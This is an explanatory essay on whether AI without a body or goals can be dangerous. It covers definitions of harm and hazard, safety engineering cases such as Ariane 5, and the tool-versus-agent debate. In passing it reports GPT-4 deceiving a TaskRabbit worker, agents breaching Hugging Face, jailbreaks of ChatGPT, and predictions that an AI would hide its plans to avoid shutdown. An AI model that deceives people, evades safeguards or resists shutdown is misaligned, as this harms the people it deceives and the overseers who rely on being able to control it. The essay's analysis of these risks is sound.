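# Whether an AI system without a body or goals of its own can be dangerous, and which harms count

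## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Part of the debate is about whether software can be dangerous at all, given that it has no body and, on most accounts, no goals of its own. Some computer scientists, investors and columnists hold that it cannot, and that the danger lies with the people who build and use it. Others reply that many things without bodies or goals are dangerous. The two camps often mean different things by "dangerous" and have different harms in mind.

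### The software in question

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators borrow, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system does this for "explicit or implicit objectives", and its outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition therefore requires an objective and the ability to influence an environment, but not a body or feelings.

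Most of the current dispute concerns language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. Such a model takes some text, gives each possible next fragment a probability, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers then train the model further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a result; the word does not imply consciousness. To build one from a language model, developers put the model in a loop. The model writes a command (open this page, run this program, send this message), ordinary software executes it, and the model receives the outcome as new text and uses it to write the next command. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, reported in February 2026 that agents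 could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By December agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can also break into other people's computers. In July 2026 agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and extracted information from its database. According to *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026), OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safeguards that would have stopped them. An agent's greater autonomy also makes it harder for anyone to step in before a failure does harm, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the February review.

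### The sceptical argument

Set out as premises, the case against calling software dangerous runs like this:

1. To harm someone, a thing has to act physically on the world.
2. Software has no body, so it cannot act physically on the world.
3. To be dangerous, a thing has to want or intend harm.
4. Software wants nothing and intends nothing.
5. So software is not dangerous in itself, and whatever danger there is comes from people.

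Premises 1 and 2 form one argument for the conclusion, and premises 3 and 4 form another. Either argument would be enough on its own, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in both.

Few writers assert all of this so plainly. Blair Fix, in his blog Economics from the Top Down (2023), relies on AI's lack of a body. He argues that living things feed, repair and copy themselves thanks to billions of years of evolution, while the computers behind a chatbot would stop within seconds if people cut the power. Without a body that sustains and copies itself, he concludes, "the existential risk posed by AI is precisely zero". SE Gyges makes the same point in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous* (2026): "you can just unplug the AI we have now". This claim differs from premise 2 because it concerns whether a machine could survive without people, and leaves open what it might do while they keep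 it running. Fix also grants that "any tool that augments human abilities is dangerous".

The premise that AI wants nothing has more defenders. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that because AI is not alive, it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions." He is arguing about whom to blame, but his own examples of mistakes without intent include machines injuring people, as when self-driving cars run over pedestrians.

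The most explicit version is a short proof in Saba's *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* It starts by supposing that some entity can cause harm. To reach that goal, the entity must devise a plan made up of subgoals. Before moving from one subgoal to the next, it has to know that it has achieved the first, which means knowing what is true now that was not true before. Saba argues that a language model cannot tell what is true from what is not, so the supposition fails, and concludes that language models "on their own are harmless".

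Saba reserves "dangerous" for an entity that can decide on a harmful goal, and separates it from "something that can cause damage or harm", such as a hurricane, a rock or a knife. His move from "can cause harm" to "has a plan to cause harm" depends on this distinction, so the proof rules out deliberate harm at most. The proof's last step is also weaker than it was, because Saba had in mind a "passive" model that only emits text. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets a report on whether its last action worked, whether or not it grasps truth.

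### Harm, hazard, risk and danger

The ordinary meaning of "dangerous" is much broader than Saba allows. Harm is an injury or loss to someone or something that matters, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. A hazard is a state or thing that could lead to harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Something is dangerous if it can cause or contribute to serious harm in circumstances that are likely enough to matter.

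A lamp cable with worn insulation is a hazard as soon as the copper is exposed. Harm occurs only if someone, such as a child, touches it and gets a shock. The risk is high if the cable lies across a nursery floor and close to nil if it is in a locked cupboard. The cable has no goals and makes no decisions, and anyone can unplug it, but it is still dangerous while it is live and within a child's reach.

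Safety engineers have long defined their terms without reference to a system's wishes. Peter Ladkin sets out the definitions that the engineer Nancy Leveson drew from years of research in the field's literature. An accident is an undesired and unplanned event that results in a specified level of loss. A hazard is a set of conditions in a system that, together with certain conditions around it, will "lead inevitably" to an accident. For example, flying below 28,000 feet over the Himalayas is a hazard because an aircraft will crash if a mountain is close ahead. People have to specify beforehand what counts as a loss, because engineering cannot determine it.

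Ladkin thinks "inevitably" is a mistake, and illustrates this with a toy world of three objects. Each object can move from property 1 to property 2 and from 2 to 3. Two of the objects make up the system and the third is its environment. The only accident is the combined state 1-2-3. From the state 1-1-3 there are two equally likely next steps, and one of them is the accident, but Leveson's definition does not class the system's condition as a hazard because the accident is not inevitable. Language models may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a definition that requires inevitability would miss much of what matters about them.

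The OECD's definitions avoid it. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call something an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of these kinds:

- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
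- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so a near miss counts as a hazard. Neither definition mentions a body, a goal or an intention. "Use" includes deliberate and accidental misuse, and "indirectly" allows for harm that comes about through a person. The headings are also broad, with psychological harm under health, damage to a person's reputation under rights, and financial loss under property. An incident can occur before a product's release, for instance if a developer infringes copyright in training a model. Perset and Aranda place two categories above the ordinary incident: the serious incident, such as a death, and the disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They let each jurisdiction decide what is serious.

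A sceptic can accept all of this and still feel that it misses the point. A frayed cable does not get around the tape an electrician wraps over it. People fear an AI that would act as an opponent and get around safeguards, and that seems to require goals.

### Three meanings of "no goals of its own"

An article on Bangor University's website says AI has "no goals of its own" and concludes that the danger lies in its master, whether that is the programmer, the corporation or the government. "No goals of its own" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

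"Without goals of its own" can mean that the system has no objective at all. A pure predictor continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely and does not work toward any outcome. The Bangor article describes language models this way, as guessing the next letter and word. That is a fair account of how the output arises, but a poor guide to the behaviour of an agent that keeps rewriting a program until it passes its tests.

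The phrase can also mean that every objective comes from people. A thermostat has an objective because someone set it to 20 degrees. It is also goal-directed, meaning that it changes its behaviour to keep producing a certain result when circumstances change. Lewis has this meaning in mind when he says that a program that plans and writes its own code is still carrying out human instructions. So does the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in his blog post *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), where he treats a system's apparently goal-oriented behaviour as "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

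A well-known test of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how much this meaning leaves open. Researchers told the model to hire a human through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, and gave it an account, a credit card and a false name. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) rightly objects that popular retellings leave out the instructions, which makes the model seem to have schemed on its own. Although people set the goal, the model generated the excuse itself. The essay explains the excuse as a statistically likely reply, but the worker got a false answer whether or not that explanation is right.

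Lastly, the phrase can mean that the system has no felt desires, so nothing matters to it. Andreessen's remark that AI is not alive fits this sense, as does the view of the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need a self-maintaining, precarious body before it could care about surviving. Di Paolo may well be right. But a thermostat is not alive either, and it holds the room at 20 degrees, so Andreessen's reason supports the claim that AI has no desires but not the claim that it has no goals. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, agrees that people project human drives onto machines that lack them, but points out that in evolution a lifeform can survive without any conscious desire to. By the same logic, he argues, an unfeeling system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies toward self-preservation.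 His system is hypothetical, so the example shows only that the idea is coherent.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, doubts that AI systems have a survival instinct. But she says of systems with access to a bank account that "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

### No body and no effect

Mitchell's bank account example also shows that having no body is different from having no effect on the world, a distinction that premises 1 and 2 blur. A system without a body lacks limbs or, in Fix's version, a metabolism. It can still affect the world, provided its output reaches an actuator, meaning anything that turns output into an effect, such as a motor, another program, or a person who follows advice. Fix's own example is the calculator, which has no body but, combined with physics, let twentieth-century armies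 aim their projectiles precisely, with gunners as the actuators.

"Acting physically" in premise 1 is therefore ambiguous. If it includes sending a signal that moves money or opens a valve, software acts physically and premise 2 is false. If it means pushing and striking with a body, premise 2 is true of most software, but premise 1 is then true only if theft, fraud and lost reputations are not harms.

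### Why the answer depends on which harms count

Much of the disagreement is about that condition. Gyges mentions a faulty software update that disrupted airline bookings in 2024, and says the worst outcome of such a failure is a passenger who cannot fly that day. That update was an ordinary human error. If an AI system had caused the same disruption, Perset and Aranda would class it as an AI incident, since financial loss counts as harm to property, while Gyges would consider it an inconvenience, even if they all agreed on the facts. Fix says that chatbots give confident false answers and calls this a problem, "but hardly an existential one"; his "precisely zero" is about extinction. Fortnow worries about malicious misuse and misplaced trust, which are among what other people mean when they call AI dangerous.

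Experts also differ on which harms they count. The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks), malfunctions (unreliable output, loss of human control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on people's autonomy). The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves those out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of what AI can do, so it isn't a full list of harms.

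Whether an AI system is dangerous depends on which losses count, and different kinds of evidence bear on these two questions. Formal definitions and the law mostly concern which losses count: who is worse off, compared with what, and who is responsible. Case reports can establish that a particular harm happened with an AI system involved, but they seldom show how often such harms happen or what would have happened without the system. Controlled experiments can isolate how a system's behavior changes with its circumstances, though in a setting the experimenters built. Surveys record what experts and the public expect and which losses they mind most. Argument alone can test whether the premises support the conclusion. The claim that harm requires a body is the easiest one to start with.

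## Whether software needs a body to do harm

The best support for the view that harm requires a body comes from safety engineering. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (2020), Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software and safety for about forty years, rejects the common belief that software itself can be unsafe. She argues that software is an abstraction, so it cannot catch fire or explode. Physical harm usually takes physical energy, and software "simply releases bits".

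That is close to premises 1 and 2 of the sceptical argument, which say that harm requires physical action and that software cannot act physically. But Leveson reaches a different conclusion because of how she analyses the systems that software controls.

### The control loop

Leveson describes control as a loop with four parts. A controller compares the current state of a process with the desired state and sends a signal to an actuator, which acts on the process. A sensor measures the result and reports it to the controller, which sends another signal if needed. In a heated house, the thermostat is the controller, the boiler is the actuator, the air is the process and a thermometer is the sensor. A person can serve as controller, actuator or sensor.

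A controller acts on its model of the process, which is a mental picture for a pilot and a set of stored values for a computer. If the model is wrong, the controller sends a command meant for a different state. Software that wrongly detects a stall in normal flight will issue the command for escaping a stall, which can endanger the aircraft. Leveson considers this mismatch between model and process the most common cause of accidents in which a controller does something unsafe.

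She uses the example of a gun to show that surroundings matter. Someone who fires it in a large deserted area, pointing it away from themselves, hurts nobody. If the same person fires it in a crowded shopping mall, the act is no longer safe, even though the gun, its reliability and the pull on the trigger are unchanged.

Her software example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The unit that measured the rocket's position and movement ran almost the same software as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out what happened:

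1. A routine for aligning the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had no need of it.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one value in the routine grew much larger than the engineers had expected.
3. The program tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value did not fit, and the code had no protection against the error.
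4. The unit reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The back-up unit, running identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The main computer read the unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit.
6. The rocket veered so sharply that the air tore its boosters loose, which set off the self-destruct system.

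The engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload and because they believed those values would stay within bounds. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) classes the loss as a system accident, in which each component works as designed and the failure comes from how the components interact.

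Leveson concludes that safety belongs to the whole system, including its people and organisations, and that nobody can establish it by examining the software alone. This gives the sceptic little support, because it implies that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and that the answer depends on what it controls. Leveson prefers to speak of software's contribution to the safety of a system, and something that contributes to serious harm can be dangerous in the ordinary sense of the word.

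### The same advice to a pharmacist and a patient

The loop also covers a chatbot that only produces text, because a person who acts on its output can be the actuator. Suppose a chatbot misplaces a decimal point and recommends 5 millilitres of a medicine instead of 0.5 to both a pharmacist and a patient at home. The pharmacist checks the answer, but the patient does not.

| Part of the loop | Pharmacist who checks | Patient who does not |
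|---|---|---|
| Controller | The chatbot proposes a dose and the pharmacist decides | The chatbot |
| Actuator | The pharmacist, who measures out the dose | The patient, who pours it |
| Process | The patient's body | The patient's body |
| Sensor | The patient's records and later check-ups | How the patient feels afterwards |

The pharmacist looks up the usual range, sees that the dose is ten times too high and corrects it, which takes a minute. The patient, however, swallows 5 millilitres. Feedback comes only after the medicine is in the body, and if it causes drowsiness, the patient may be unable to report anything. The chatbot's model of the process is also poor because it contains only what the user typed. If the patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the chatbot's answer cannot allow for it.

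The pharmacist may not keep checking carefully, though. Leveson describes how the chemical plant at Bhopal in India became steadily less safe before its disastrous gas leak in 1984. Its owners cut staff, put off maintenance and did away with refrigeration, until almost any slip could have caused a major accident. A pharmacy could also become less safe over time, even with no change to the software. If the chatbot has been right 500 times in a row and the queue is long, the pharmacist may only glance at its next answer.

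Software other than chatbots can also cause this kind of harm. In a 2025 report listed by her research group, MIT PSAS, Leveson and Stephen Powell say that flaws in new health-record software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs contributed to patients' deaths.

Safety engineers have recently begun to apply Leveson's methods to advanced AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI system can be either the controller or the controlled process in a loop. It is the controller when it gives dosing advice, and the controlled process when its developer's staff train and monitor it. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI system may create a hazard even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes one such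 hazard, in which a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

### From output to world

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat a body as one of several channels through which an AI system can act, and say that the system's effects depend on which actions its connections permit.

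A chatbot can do harm mainly through people who act on what it writes. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives examples such as an AI system persuading a farmer to use an unsafe pesticide, and a chatbot talking a person with mental health problems out of seeking help. People who can't be persuaded may still act if they are paid, and deception works on people who would refuse if they knew the purpose. The GPT-4 test with the TaskRabbit worker involved both payment and deception. People can also do a harmless-looking part of a job, such as forwarding a parcel, without knowing what the whole job is for.

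AI agents can often act without a person as an intermediary. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 agents up to the end of 2024. Its criteria included "directness of impact", meaning that a system's actions affect the world with little or no human mediation. Three-quarters of the agents specialised in writing software or operating computers, so they acted directly mostly on files, accounts and websites. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also worked through computer networks.

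Most money is records on computers, and most payments are messages that change those records. An agent with the right password can therefore spend or steal money without handling cash. Money also lets the agent do more through the other channels, because it can buy labour, equipment and computing power.

Software has also run machines directly for decades. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot who, as part of a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front of him and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path. The designers had programmed the software to switch to a better-placed missile when this happened, so it fired a live one.

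### The dictator and the crime boss

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people, if built with anything like present methods, would cause human extinction. On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* argues that an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet is not confined to its owner's servers. It could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, and it could do anything online that a remote worker or a hacker can do. It might also take control of robots, or a company might put it in charge of them. The page compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

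*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum essay, similarly compares an AI without a body to a dictator, and credits the comparison to Karl von Wendt. A dictator cannot invade a country on his own, yet he can still greatly change the world. MIT Sloan quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, making the same point about machines that cannot pull levers: "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

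The comparison works against premise 1. A dictator's physical strength contributes almost nothing to an invasion, and his army would still march if he sent his orders as text, provided the generals believed the orders came from him. But soldiers and officials obey him because they expect pay, fear punishment or accept his right to command, and he usually needed years and many allies to reach that position. Likewise, a crime boss who gives orders from a cell has usually built his organisation before going to prison. An AI may lack such a following and would then have to build one, and the comparison doesn't show how hard that would be.

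The book's website offers a small piece of evidence that people will take an AI's side. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model prone to flattering its users, many of them demanded it back, though the model had not tried to recruit them. So attachment to a model can lead people to act. But complaining to a company takes little effort, and the demands don't show how many of those users would break the law for a chatbot.

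A sceptic can also object that people have long been able to hack, bribe and deceive, and have not caused human extinction. *Memetic Judo #2* replies that few people want extinction, and that an AI might combine skills and speed that would otherwise require a large and perfectly coordinated team. This reply relies on the essay's assumptions that the AI is at least as skilled as human experts and has a goal that most people would resist. The harm to the patient who takes 5 millilitres requires neither assumption, since the patient only has to trust the AI's answer.

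### Harm without a release of energy

Leveson's remark about energy is narrower than premise 1, because she says only that physical harm usually requires physical energy. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* she had already criticised older theories that treat every accident as an unwanted release or disruption of energy. She argued that as people come to depend on information systems, missing or incorrect information can lead to physical, scientific or financial losses.

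When a harm requires energy, the software does not have to supply it. Ariane 5's engines and the air rushing past supplied the force that broke the rocket apart, and in the dosing example, the medicine's chemistry does the damage. Similarly, pulling a trigger takes little force because the cartridge already contains the energy that drives the bullet.

Some losses don't depend on how much energy is used to cause them. Erasing the only copy of ten years' research uses no more electricity than erasing a duplicate. A thief who alters a bank's records can ruin a customer without going near her. A false entry in a criminal record can cause someone to lose a job. If a hospital record omits an allergy, a nurse may give the patient the wrong drug and physically injure them. Threatening or abusive messages can leave a person too anxious to work.

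All of these involve something physical, since records are stored on disks and distress occurs in a brain. But premise 1 was about the body of whatever causes the harm, and in these cases the only body involved may be the victim's.

Leveson and Thomas's examples of losses include damage to reputation and leaks of sensitive information. Someone who thinks that only death and bodily injury matter could dismiss these examples. But in the dosing example, software without a body causes bodily injury. So premise 1 fails even on this narrow view of harm, if it means that whatever causes harm must have a body.

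### Refusal, delay and the off switch

Every channel still depends on people or equipment that the software does not fully control. People can refuse, machines can break down, and someone can cut the power. Writers who fear AI accept much of this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, an AI acting outside human control would need people to do its physical work and human industry to supply its electricity and hardware.

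*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the sceptical version of this point the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would have reason to preserve humanity, because it would need people to supply energy and chips until the whole economy ran without human labour. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested that people would notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and would turn the computers off.

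How much protection refusal gives depends on how many people a plan needs and whether others can replace them. If a plan needs twenty particular people, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If a plan needs any one of 500 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Software can write to 500 people almost as easily as to one, so refusal is a weak defence against plans that need only one willing person. But if each of the 500 also has a 1 per cent chance of calling the police, the chance that somebody calls is also more than 99 per cent. These figures are invented, and finding the real ones would require evidence.

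Dependence on people also limits how quickly software can do harm. Software can delete a database or send a payment in seconds, but it can't get a factory built faster than the builders can work, and the delay gives others a chance to notice. Dependence on people does less to limit the scale of harm when many copies of the same software are running. Ariane 5's back-up unit was no help because it contained the same error as the main one. A hospital that checked a chatbot's advice with a second copy of the same chatbot could miss an error for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if important institutions rely on shared models, they may fail at the same time.

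An off switch helps only if somebody uses it in time. Ariane 5 began to break up about two seconds after its inertial reference units failed, too soon for anyone to intervene. The shutdown also contributed to the failure. The inquiry board called the decision to stop the processor fatal, because the rocket could not fly without the unit, and suggested that the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates.

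Unplugging one computer would also not shut down the most capable AI systems, because they run across many. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies are trying out several layers of defence that would detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their computing resources.

*Can’t we just unplug it?*, another forum essay, lists six properties that make any system hard to shut down, whether or not it involves AI:

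- It gains power quickly, like a flash flood.
- People fail to see the danger, as with a hidden reservoir of disease.
- It has no single point of failure, like the internet.
- Others depend on it, as they do on a large bank.
- It can defend itself, like an army.
- It spreads, like a wildfire.

The essay also raises the question of who the "we" in its title is. People who rely on a system have a reason to keep it running even when it harms others. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies this point to AI companies, which are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. That reluctance is an obstacle to shutting down an AI even if the AI has no goals.

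None of this shows that an AI could bring about a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki break one route to extinction into stages: an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe follows, and recovery fails too. They insist that each stage needs its own evidence. The case against premise 1 covers only the first stage, by showing that software can have serious effects without a body. It doesn't show how likely those effects are to spread or how often people would fail to stop them.

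The book's website goes further and predicts that an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until it could run on computers that nobody would turn off. That prediction assumes that the AI has goals and that being switched off would interfere with them.

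## Whether a system must have goals to be dangerous

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that a dangerous thing must want or intend harm, is false of danger in general. A frayed cable is dangerous but has no wants or intentions, and the same was true of the software that brought down Ariane 5. A sceptic could still make the narrower claim that AI without goals is no worse than other faulty equipment, and that only goals would make it an opponent. Judging that claim requires separating the harm a system can do without goals from the harm goals would add.

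### Four routes to harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, and misalignment when a system pursues something that conflicts with what people want. Systemic risks come from the way many systems fit into an economy or a society, even if each system behaves well. The paper treats accidents as worsening the other risks, but an accident can also do harm by itself. A system with no goals of its own can therefore cause harm when a person uses it for a harmful purpose, when it makes an error, when it pursues a badly chosen target literally, or when its effects combine with those of other systems and institutions.

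In misuse, the user supplies the goal. Suppose 1,000 people would like to extort money from hospitals by breaking into their computers, but only 10 of them know how. If a program enables 200 of them to do it, there are twenty times as many capable attackers, although nobody's wishes have changed. The size of the danger therefore depends partly on the program, even if a sceptic blames the attackers. Grey and Segerie expect AI to remove such bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could do what used to take a team of experts. Safeguards offer limited protection. Bengio notes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that people took only a few months to find ways around ChatGPT's restrictions on racist, insulting and violent text.

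An AI system can harm people by mistake, without anyone intending harm. For example, a chatbot that misplaces a decimal point can lead a patient to take ten times the right dose. Even a low error rate can produce frequent errors when many people use the same system. If a chatbot answers a million questions about doses a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong, it gives ten wrong answers a day.

### A ranking program that counts only minutes

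A system can also cause harm by doing exactly what its designers told it to. *The HAL dilemma* (Brookings, 2025) argues that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion, because people are bad at specifying what they want.

Suppose a video site's ranking program has one instruction, which is to show whichever item people will watch for longest. Viewers watch item A for 10 minutes on average, and it harms nobody. They watch item B for 12 minutes, but it harms 1 viewer in 1,000, perhaps by promoting a dangerous diet. The program compares 12 with 10 and shows B. Over ten million views, each by a different person, the results are:

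- B brings in 120 million minutes of viewing, compared with 100 million for A.
- B harms 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000 people, compared with none for A.

The site gains 20 million minutes, or 2,000 for each person harmed. The program's score does not include injuries, so the program did not weigh them and decide to accept them. It would still choose B if B harmed every viewer, as long as people kept watching for 12 minutes.

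The designers could subtract a penalty of *h* minutes for each person harmed. B's score would then be 12 − *h*/1,000, which is lower than A's score of 10 only if *h* exceeds 2,000. To set the penalty, the designers would have to decide how many minutes of viewing time one injury outweighs. They would also have to measure the injuries, which is much harder than timing a video. A small trial might not find any, since the chance that nobody is harmed among 500 viewers is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent.

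These figures are invented, but Brookings gives a real example, YouTube's recommender, which it says maximised engagement by promoting controversy and misinformation. Scoring the items and showing the top one is enough to cause this harm. Brookings describes such programs as eliminating obstacles to their objectives, but showing a more gripping video doesn't remove an obstacle, and the description makes the programs sound more like adversaries than they are.

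### Harm from many systems at once

Sometimes each system gives good results on its own and harm appears only when they are combined. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of navigation apps, which critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere accuse of making traffic worse. Braess's paradox, a standard puzzle about road networks, shows how traffic can get worse even when every driver is given the best route for them.

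Imagine two routes from a suburb to a city. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. One route begins with its narrow stretch and the other ends with it. If 4,000 drivers split evenly, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a very short link that lets drivers take both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. An app that finds each driver the quickest route now sends everyone that way, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Any single driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does.

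Institutions can cause harm in a similar way. Bengio compares companies to misaligned AI systems. Society wants companies to provide useful goods and services, but the instruction they can follow is closer to "maximise profit while respecting laws". A company may pollute a river and pay the fine because the fine is smaller than the profit, even if none of its employees wants a dirty river. A video site that sells advertising also has a reason to keep its ranking program even after someone reports the 10,000 injuries.

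None of the four routes requires the system to have a goal of its own. The sceptic's narrower claim is still open because goals might add a further and worse danger. If they do, developers might be able to avoid that danger by building systems without goals.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made such a proposal in 2012. It was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or ask for another.

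Karnofsky calls this kind of program a tool and contrasts it with an agent. Both use data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then displays that action with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, so Karnofsky argued that even a very capable AI could run as a tool. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but saw no reason to expect "intentional trickery". Some people had objected that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend that people collect more.

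Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the tool AI proposal sounds safer in English than it would look as a working program. On a hard problem, a planner cannot examine every possible action. Even for Rubik's Cube, where a computer can predict the result of any sequence of turns, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. So the plan a user sees depends on which plans the search finds as well as how the program scores them.

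The user may also be unable to check the plan. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers might therefore reward the planner for giving users an accurate understanding of what will happen. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example of how that could go wrong, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner outputs a forecast that he will certainly die soon, because it predicts that reading this will lead him to kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost and make the forecast accurate.

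This example is consistent with Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no motives. The planner has none, and it goes wrong for the same reason as the ranking program, because its score omits something that matters to the patient. But the example also shows that displaying a plan can itself affect the world, so removing the step that carries out the plan doesn't make the remaining steps safe.

### From planner to agent

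Karnofsky's safeguard also depends on a person standing between the plan and the action. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* describes a simple way to replace that person, by telling a planning tool to "repeatedly come up with actions that would make goal X more likely" and then carrying out those actions. If the goal is to get a broken website working again, the planner may first suggest restarting the server. A short program restarts it and, if the site is still down, prompts the planner for another suggestion. The planner still suggests one action at a time, but the planner and the program together are goal-directed. Bengio cites Auto-GPT, software that puts a language model in this kind of loop, as evidence that people can turn models with little or no agency into goal-driven systems.

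People often have good reasons to let software act without their approval. In the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator describes this as routine. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once the answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator adds that learning to do this without causing a mess took long experience and many errors. Yudkowsky points out in his reply to Karnofsky that most software already runs without human approval for each action, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

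Gwern argues that competition also encourages people to let programs act without human approval. Suppose a trading program takes 1 second to decide and a person takes 9 seconds to approve the decision. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 10 seconds to 9.1, while removing the person cuts it to 1. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human players' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

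Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem. It can also refrain from acting when action would not help, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. The argument also leaves out the harm an agent might do while learning. Today's language models are evidence against it, because they acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text rather than by acting. Developers then built agents out of those models, as one would expect from his argument from competition.

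A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a case where someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. Despite the paper's title, the tool doesn't have to want anything to recommend this.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. This shows that people did not stay with tools when they had the choice, but not whether they should have.

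### Services with limited tasks

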